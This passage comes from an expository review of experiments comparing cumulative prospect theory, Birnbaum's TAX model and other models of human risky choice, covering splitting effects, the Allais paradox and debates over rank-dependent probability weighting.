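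These experiments do not settle how practice with feedback would affect choices, because participants did not see the result of one choice before making the next. Learning from outcomes can change other choices between gambles. Many people prefer a 1 percent chance of $100 to a sure $1 when they read a description of the options, but people who learn about the options by sampling them often take the sure $1. One reason, Birnbaum notes, is that a person who draws a small sample may never see the $100.

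### Taking the Allais paradox apart

Splitting also offers an explanation of the paradox that prospect theory was built to explain. The original Allais problems change two things at once: the prize that the two gambles share, and the way the branches are merged. Splitting the branches first separates the two changes. For example, the choice between

($1 million, 0.11; $0, 0.89) and ($2 million, 0.10; $0, 0.90)

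becomes, in matched form, a choice between

($1 million, 0.10; $1 million, 0.01; $0, 0.89) and ($2 million, 0.10; $0, 0.01; $0, 0.89).

The step from the first choice to the second tests coalescing, given transitivity. Changing the shared $0 on the 0.89 branch to $1 million or $2 million then tests restricted branch independence. Merging the branches tests coalescing again.

EU predicts the same preference throughout. Under original prospect theory without editing, the preference can change only when branches are split or merged. Under CPT, it can change only when the shared prize changes. Under TAX, either change can alter it.

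When the shared prize is $2 million, the merged choice is between

E = ($2 million, 0.89; $1 million, 0.11) and F = ($2 million, 0.99; $0, 0.01).

With the prior parameters, E is worth about $1.54 million and F about $1.28 million, so TAX favours the safer gamble. In matched form the gambles are

E = ($2 million, 0.89; $1 million, 0.10; $1 million, 0.01)
F = ($2 million, 0.89; $2 million, 0.10; $0, 0.01)

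and both have weights of 0.461, 0.380 and 0.320, from best to worst. E is now worth

(0.461 × 2 + 0.380 × 1 + 0.320 × 1) / 1.161 = 1.40

and F is worth

(0.461 × 2 + 0.380 × 2 + 0.320 × 0) / 1.161 = 1.45

in millions of dollars, so TAX favours the riskier gamble. Splitting E's lower branch raises the share of weight on $1 million from 46 to 60 percent, which makes E worse. Splitting F's upper branch lowers the share on $0 from 36 to 28 percent, which makes F better.

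Birnbaum first tested this kind of dissection in 2004, with 350 participants and smaller prizes. The safer gamble paid $40 with probability 0.20, and the riskier one paid $98 or $2 with probability 0.10 each. Both paid a shared prize with probability 0.80. Birnbaum and colleagues repeated the test with 408 people, using the columns of tickets described above.

| Shared prize | Form | Chose riskier gamble, 2004 | Chose riskier gamble, repeat | CPT favours | TAX favours |
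|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Merged | 62% | 62% | Riskier | Riskier |
| $2 | Matched | 36% | 45% | Riskier | Safer |
| $40 | Matched | 46% | 43% | Safer | Safer |
| $98 | Matched | 57% | 55% | Safer | Riskier |
| $98 | Merged | 22% | 11% | Safer | Safer |

In the merged rows, most people choose the riskier gamble when the shared prize is $2 and the safer one when it is $98, which is the usual Allais paradox. In matched form, the majority choices are reversed. No version of CPT can explain why choices change between merged and matched forms, and original prospect theory without editing cannot explain why they change with the shared prize in matched form.

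TAX predicted choices less well in a second series, with prizes of $100, $50 and $7. In the repeat, 73 percent chose the riskier gamble in a matched choice where TAX predicted a preference for the safer one, and raising the shared prize from $7 to $100 made no reliable difference.

Weber, working independently, also found that splitting the outcomes eliminated the Allais paradox.

### Why branch independence fails in the opposite direction

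The matched rows of the table differ only in the shared prize, so the preference depends on how the weights of the other two branches change. The riskier gamble pays $58 more than the safer one on the better of these branches and $38 less on the worse. With linear utility, a person therefore chooses the riskier gamble if the ratio of the better branch's weight to the worse branch's weight is more than 38/58, or about 0.66. With the curved utility function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for CPT, the ratio must be more than 0.77.

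| Model | Ratio when shared prize is $2 | Ratio when shared prize is $98 | Ratio needed to choose riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPT | 2.50 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| TAX | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

In CPT, the inverse-S curve makes the ratio fall as the shared prize rises, so people should switch from the riskier gamble to the safer one.

When the shared prize is $2, TAX transfers a quarter of the better branch's weight to each of the two branches below it. The worse branch gains as much weight as it loses, so the ratio of the better branch's weight to the worse branch's is 0.50. When the shared prize is $98, equal amounts of weight move from the shared branch to the other two. This raises the ratio, so TAX predicts that people will switch from the safer gamble to the riskier one.

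CPT could produce this second pattern with a differently shaped curve. But it can explain the ordinary Allais paradox only with the inverse-S shape, and it must treat merged and matched forms alike.

In some data, switches in the direction TAX predicts only modestly outnumber those in the direction CPT predicts. Birnbaum also tested the example used above to define restricted branch independence, in which, apart from the shared prize, one gamble pays $44 or $40 and the other pays $98 or $10. Counting two earlier samples, 984 pairs of answers switched in the direction TAX predicts and 649 in the direction CPT predicts. The most common response, given in 2,437 pairs, was to choose the riskier gamble both times. The prior parameters wrongly predicted that most people would choose the safer gamble when the shared prize was $2.

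### Repeating the Allais choices

Random error could also distort the Allais results. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form*, had 211 students make every choice twice, about 20 minutes apart. In merged form, an estimated 48 percent of one group truly switched from the riskier to the safer gamble as the shared prize rose from $2 to $98. In the other group, where the prize rose from $4 to $96, the estimate was 65 percent. In matched form, the estimates for this usual Allais switch were only 6 and 11 percent, while 25 and 17 percent switched the other way.

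In the same experiment, TAX mispredicted the majority preference in 4 of the 13 main choices. In those four, people tended to favour the gamble with more possible prizes. CPT mispredicted the same four and four others.

TAX also implies that splitting both branches of a gamble in the same way lowers its value. For example, a 50–50 gamble on $98 or $2 is worth $34 as two branches but $30.80 as four equally likely ones. But this kind of splitting had little effect on choices. Birnbaum and Schmidt suggest that the share of weight a branch transfers should be δ/n instead of δ/(n + 1), which would give this gamble the same value in both forms.

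Ulrich Schmidt, an economist at the University of Kiel, also ran a smaller but more intensive experiment with Birnbaum and Miriam Schneider, reported in *Testing Independence Conditions in the Presence of Errors and Splitting Effects* (2010). They gave 54 students 176 choices each, with every test repeated four times, and paid each student according to one choice drawn at random. The students were paying attention, since they violated dominance in only 7 of 432 choices where it was easy to see. Yet splitting branches changed their preferences in 9 of 14 tests, even after correction for error.

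Violations of EU's independence axiom appeared in all six tests in merged form. In matched form, two tests showed no violations, two showed violations in the opposite direction from the usual paradox, and one showed only small violations in both directions. The sixth still showed the usual pattern, so splitting does not account for every violation of EU. That test was a common ratio problem, in which the chances of winning in both gambles shrink by the same factor. In it, 46 percent of the students truly preferred a 1 percent chance of €46 to a 2 percent chance of €23, but a sure €23 to a 50 percent chance of €46.

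The Kiel experiment also weakens one of the earlier findings against CPT. Participants often violated upper cumulative independence in their raw choices, but the violations were not statistically significant once the model allowed for error. With only 54 people and an error rate of 22 percent on one of the two choices, the test could have missed a real effect.

When choices were in matched form, the students did not significantly violate any of the weaker independence conditions that CPT requires. A defender could therefore restrict CPT to matched choices, but the theory would then no longer explain the Allais paradox, which appears mainly in merged choices. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with CPT's separate valuation of each gamble, because the way to split a gamble into matched form depends on the gamble it is compared with.

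## Prospect theory's defenders, rival models and the measurement of risk attitudes

### The case for keeping CPT

CPT's main defenders accept that people violate it. The economist Peter Wakker, of Erasmus University Rotterdam, keeps a bibliography in which 59 entries report violations of prospect theory. Yet Wakker (2023) argues in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* that CPT is still the best description of risky choice, because many more findings support it and nobody has offered a workable replacement. *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* (Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues, 2020), which Wakker co-wrote, argues that a theory should be judged not by any single test but by all the tests of it and by its success in applications such as insurance and asset pricing.

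Such applications need a model that can value any distribution of gains and losses. CPT can do this, but TAX needs a list of branches, and the possible returns on a share do not come with one. Wakker also describes splitting effects as framing effects that contradict every economic theory in which preferences are transitive and respect dominance, so they give an economist no reason to replace CPT with another such theory. Wakker (2024), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, ranks TAX and a related model of Birnbaum's as the most advanced accounts of these effects, but considers them unsuited to economic applications because they depend on framing and allow violations of dominance.

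He is harsher about formulas that weight each probability separately, as original prospect theory did. He gives the example of a gamble with 100 equally likely branches, where one pays nothing and the others pay between 1.00001 and 1.00099. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, such a formula makes the gamble worth a sure 6.9, more than six times its best prize. This objection does not apply to TAX, because its values are averages.

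Birnbaum's answer to the defence of CPT rests on the proofs in the first section. CPT rules out violations of dominance and coalescing whatever the shapes of W and u, so new parameter estimates cannot repair it. Kellen and colleagues accept this argument. Extending the theory, as third-generation prospect theory does, may not help either. Birnbaum (2017), in *Empirical evaluation of third-generation prospect theory*, points out that he and a co-author had tested and rejected the extension's main ideas in 1998, ten years before it was published.

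An economist who needs one value for each distribution can still use CPT as an approximation. But CPT predicts the choices wrongly even if the violations are described as framing effects. The experiments used to estimate its parameters also present gambles in a particular form, and a different form might have produced different parameters.

Wakker also counted studies of how splitting affects the value of a gamble with gains. In nine of them splitting mostly raised the value, in three it mostly lowered it, and in five it did each about equally often. He concludes that the effects are volatile. The count is not a good test of TAX, because TAX predicts that splitting the best branch raises the value and splitting the worst branch lowers it. The overall result therefore depends on which branches the experimenters split. Wakker acknowledges that Birnbaum's analyses explain why the effect can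 go either way. According to Kellen and colleagues, one of the nine studies, a 2017 paper by Ido Erev and co-authors, found no splitting effect.

### A direct test of rank dependence

Wakker made this count while criticising an experiment by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested whether the weight of a prize depends on its rank at all. Their main experiment used gambles of the form

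($X, p; $24, 0.30; $18, 0.70 − p).

They raised the $24 prize by $5 and looked for the reduction in the $18 prize, k, that would leave the person indifferent. A person who gives the $24 branch more weight will accept a larger reduction. If utility is nearly straight over these amounts,

k = $5 × (weight of the $24 branch / weight of the $18 branch).

They then varied X. The $24 is the middle prize when X is $32 and the best prize when X is $21, although its probability does not change. The $18 is the worst prize in both cases. Standard estimates of CPT imply that k should be 22 to 46 percent lower when X is the best prize than when it is the middle one. In the experiment, k changed by no more than 3 percent.

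CPT could explain this if W were nearly a straight line. But when Bernheim and Sprenger changed the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed, people's answers implied a clearly curved W over the same range. They concluded that people distort probabilities without regard to rank. They also found that splitting a branch into two with almost equal prizes lowered the gamble's value, and suggested that people dislike gambles with many outcomes.

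Abdellaoui and colleagues doubt that the main experiment measured preferences. Each person answered 980 questions, most about gambles that differed by only a few dollars. People might have saved effort by ignoring X, which was the same on both sides, in which case its rank could not affect their choices. The critics prefer a 2007 experiment by Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg, which used larger differences and found that weights changed with rank. Some weights also changed when ranks did not, which contradicts CPT. Bernheim and Sprenger had foreseen the problem with the shared prize and run a second test without one, which also found no rank dependence. Wakker replies that this test made the gambles more complex and kept the small differences.

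Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, tested for rank dependence again with 697 people recruited online. They added visual displays and practice with the probabilities, and in six of the seven conditions each person made only nine decisions. Some conditions had prizes 4 or 16 times larger. Rank still made almost no difference. They also argue that boredom or low stakes would also have hidden people's responses to probabilities, but those responses were clear in the 2020 experiment.

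Wakker argues that the new experiment mostly enlarged the wrong amounts. He says people are motivated by the difference between the two gambles, and only one condition with real payments raised that difference, from $5 to $20. He adds that failing to find an effect is weak evidence against it unless the researchers show that their test could have detected it. Bernheim and Sprenger replied in 2023 that he had begun to stress these differences only after seeing the new experiment, and that no simple shortcut fits their results. Wakker denies changing his argument and calculates that the average difference in the 2007 experiment was almost three times the usual $5. He had also announced that Hirshman and Wu were preparing a replication that would correct the faults he saw.

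The results are also a problem for TAX, because its transfers depend on rank. The table compares the averages over all seven conditions, scaled to a $5 increase, with values calculated from the prior parameters. In these conditions, X has a probability of 0.40 and the other two prizes have a probability of 0.30 each.

| Rank of X | k predicted by TAX | Average k observed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | $2.50 | $4.47 |
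| Middle | $1.61 | $4.34 |
| Best | $3.39 | $4.39 |

TAX predicts that k will more than double when X moves from the middle to the top, whereas CPT predicts a large fall. A curved utility function would lower all three TAX predictions in the same proportion, so they would still differ. Setting δ to zero makes them equal, while the curve of t still allows for distorted responses to probabilities. The observed pattern is therefore what TAX would predict without any transfer of weight.

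The condition with real payments and a $20 difference is a partial exception. There the scaled k was $4.07 when X was the best prize and $3.52 when it was in the middle, a gap of about twice its standard error. TAX predicts a gap in this direction and CPT predicts the opposite, but the gap is only about a fifth as large as the prior parameters imply. A condition with hypothetical payments and a larger difference did not show this effect.

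Tests of restricted branch independence also provide evidence that rank affects decision weights. Wakker considers those results more damaging to CPT than Bernheim and Sprenger's, because the weights fell where CPT predicts they should rise. Humphrey and Verschoor found the same pattern among small farmers in Uganda.

### A model that sometimes ignores probabilities

Kellen and colleagues compared TAX and CPT with a model that does not use rank for gambles with only gains. At the University of Basel, 55 people each made 313 choices in a two-hour session. Birnbaum's test problems were mixed in with many others, and all the gambles appeared as coloured pie charts. In two problems where the dominance was obvious, nobody chose the worse gamble in one and 7 percent chose it in the other. But in the $96 pair described earlier, 78 percent chose the dominated gamble. When the experimenters multiplied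 the prizes by 1.5, 71 percent did, and 60 percent did both times.

Splitting also changed people's choices. In one problem, 62 percent chose the first of these gambles:

($100, 0.85; $50, 0.15) or ($100, 0.95; $8, 0.05).

Only 29 percent did so when the same choice appeared as

($100, 0.85; $50, 0.10; $50, 0.05) or ($100, 0.85; $100, 0.10; $8, 0.05).

In the third model, extended decision field theory, a person imagines possible results of the two gambles one after another, keeps a running total of the differences, and chooses when the total favours one gamble strongly enough. In the original theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, people imagine each branch in proportion to its probability, so on average the model favours the same gambles as EU.

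Sudeep Bhatia added lapses in 2014. With probability φ the person samples a branch according to the stated probabilities, and otherwise every branch is equally likely to come to mind. In a gamble with n branches and only gains, a branch with probability p therefore has the weight

φp + (1 − φ)/n.

The average estimate of φ for gains in the Basel experiment was 0.64, so people ignored the probabilities in about a third of their samples. This is enough to produce splitting effects. In the gamble ($96, 0.90; $12, 0.10), $96 has a weight of 0.756. Splitting its branch raises its total weight to 0.816, because two of the three branches now pay $96. Splitting the $12 branch instead lowers the weight of $96 to 0.696.

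The same mechanism produces violations of dominance. With linear utility and φ = 0.64, the dominated gamble in the $96 pair is worth $79.63 and the dominating one $70.77. The weight of a 0.05 branch is 0.152 in both gambles, whether it pays $90 or $14. In matched form, the dominating gamble is worth more, as in TAX. Splitting both halves of a 50–50 gamble equally does not change its value, which agrees with Birnbaum and Schmidt's results better than the original TAX formula does.

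Kellen and colleagues fitted the models to each person's choices and compared the fits using a measure that penalises flexibility. TAX did better than CPT for 89 percent of the participants, and extended decision field theory did better than both for 80 percent. Extended decision field theory and CPT each had ten parameters per person, and TAX had twelve. For the problems that test the paradoxes, the rank correlation between predicted and observed choice rates was 0.69 for TAX, 0.67 for extended decision field theory and 0.10 for CPT.

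Both successful models underestimated the effect of splitting in the example above. TAX predicted a fall from 62 to 49 percent, and extended decision field theory predicted a fall from 71 to 52 percent. The overall advantage of extended decision field theory may come partly from its assumption that people choose less consistently between gambles whose prizes vary widely, rather than from its weights. The versions of TAX and CPT in the comparison did not include this assumption.

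An older finding that Kellen and colleagues cite also favours their preferred model. In a 1980 experiment by John Payne and co-authors, 83 percent preferred the first of these gambles:

($40, 0.30; $30, 0.50; $15, 0.20) or ($74, 0.50; $30, 0.10; −$25, 0.40).

When the experimenters subtracted $60 from every prize, 67 percent preferred the second gamble, which was now the only one with a chance of winning anything. Extended decision field theory predicts both majority choices. With its prior parameters, TAX predicts the first majority choice, but it still gives the first gamble a higher value than the second after the subtraction (−$26.90 against −$49.90).

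The weak point of extended decision field theory is that it cannot produce violations of restricted branch independence. Its weights depend only on the probabilities and the number of branches, so changing a shared prize from one gain to another cannot reverse a preference. The Basel experiment did not test this property. Kellen and colleagues suggest modifying the model so that either people who ignore the probabilities think more often about the worse prizes, or attention moves between prizes that are adjacent in rank. Either change can produce the violations, but both bring rank back into the model.

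In 2006, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed a more radical alternative without weights, the priority heuristic. A person first compares the worst prizes and, if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, takes the gamble with the better one. Otherwise the person compares the probabilities of the worst prizes and, if they differ by at least 0.10, takes the gamble with the lower one. The person compares the best prizes only if neither of these steps settles the choice. They reported that this rule predicted majority choices in several published data sets better than CPT did. Birnbaum replied with problems on which it fails. In his 2008 test with the gambles S, R, S′ and R′, described above, the worst prize is always $7. Its probability is 0.10 in S and 0.30 in R, so the rule predicts that people will choose S. In the second choice, the probability is 0.20 in S′ and 0.10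 in R′, so the rule predicts R′. Most of the students preferred the opposite gamble in both choices.

### Utility, probability or transferred weight

These models also lead to different conclusions about a person who makes a cautious choice. Suppose someone values a 50–50 chance of $100 or nothing at $33.33. This person may weight the two prizes equally and have a curved utility function, u(x) = x^0.63. Or utility may be linear and the person may distort the probability, with W(0.5) equal to 1/3. In TAX, a transfer of weight with δ = 1 can explain the same valuation.

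More gambles of the same kind will not settle the question. When a gamble has only one prize above zero, its value is the weight of that prize multiplied by its utility. Raising both the weight and the utility to the same power leaves every choice unchanged. In the example, squaring both would describe the person quite differently but give the same value of $33.33. Wakker uses this argument against Bernheim and Sprenger's estimates of probability weighting, which came from gambles with one nonzero prize.

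Adding $1,000 to both prizes helps to separate the effects of utility and weights. If the caution comes from the curved power function above, the person should value the new gamble at just under $1,050, because the function is almost straight over the $100 between the prizes. If the caution comes from the weights and utility is linear, the value is $1,033.33. The distinction matters in practice because someone with curved utility has little reason to insure against small losses, while someone who overweights bad outcomes may pay well above the expected loss for insurance.

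But this comparison cannot tell CPT from TAX. For two-branch gambles with only gains and a δ of zero or more, TAX gives the same values as CPT with

W(p) = (1 − δ/3) t(p) / [t(p) + t(1 − p)]

for every p between 0 and 1. To distinguish the two theories, researchers need gambles with more branches or different displays of the same gamble. For example, suppose that a person follows TAX with the prior parameters and a researcher fits CPT with linear utility to that person's value for a 0.90 chance of $96 and otherwise $12. The estimate of W(0.90) will be 0.55 from the two-branch display, 0.63 if the display splits the upper branch and 0.40 if it splits the lower one. The person's attitude to risk is the same in all three cases.

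Kellen and colleagues show how little researchers can learn from two-branch gambles. They reanalysed a 2008 experiment by Jörg Rieskamp, in which 30 people each made 180 choices between such gambles. TAX did better than CPT for only 56 percent of the participants. For gains, the average δ was −0.05, with a range of uncertainty from −0.23 to 0.13, and the utility exponent was 0.52. In the fitted model, people's caution thus came from curved utility instead of transferred weight. With these estimates, TAX still predicted the general pattern of Birnbaum's paradoxes, because the curve of t can produce splitting effects without a transfer.

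The Basel experiment included gambles with up to five branches, but the average δ for gains was again close to zero, at −0.12. The average utility exponent was 0.43. A person with these parameters would value the 50–50 chance of $100 or nothing at about $22. Curved utility alone would give $20, and the small transfer of weight to the higher outcome adds about $2.

Kellen and colleagues checked whether their method could detect a transfer by simulating people with known values of δ. The median estimate was 1.01 when the true value was 1, and 0.51 when it was 0.5. They also fitted TAX with linear utility to the gambles with gains of up to $150, so that curved utility could not account for effects of the transfer. The median δ was still only 0.19. The method is therefore unlikely to explain the low estimates, although the choice of problems may have affected how people behaved. With a δ this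 low, TAX does not predict the violations of restricted branch independence that Birnbaum reported, so one value of δ does not seem to fit all the experiments.

Averages can also hide differences between people. *The empirical adequacy of cumulative prospect theory*, a 2017 article that combines a review with new experiments, concludes that EU describes some choices well. It also finds that, where EU fails, rank-dependent models without CPT's special treatment of losses describe more choices than CPT does.

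Some apparent attitudes to risk may not be about risk. Ryan Oprea, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran an experiment in which people valued sure payments that he described in the same piecemeal way as gambles. Their valuations showed errors similar to those that prospect theory describes for gambles. Critics replied in 2025 that many participants had been confused. Oprea answers that the critics overestimate the confusion and that the errors still lean in the direction prospect theory predicts. If he is right, the weights that researchers estimate partly reflect the difficulty of combining several numbers. That would fit the origins of TAX in judgments of morality and personality, which involved no gambles.
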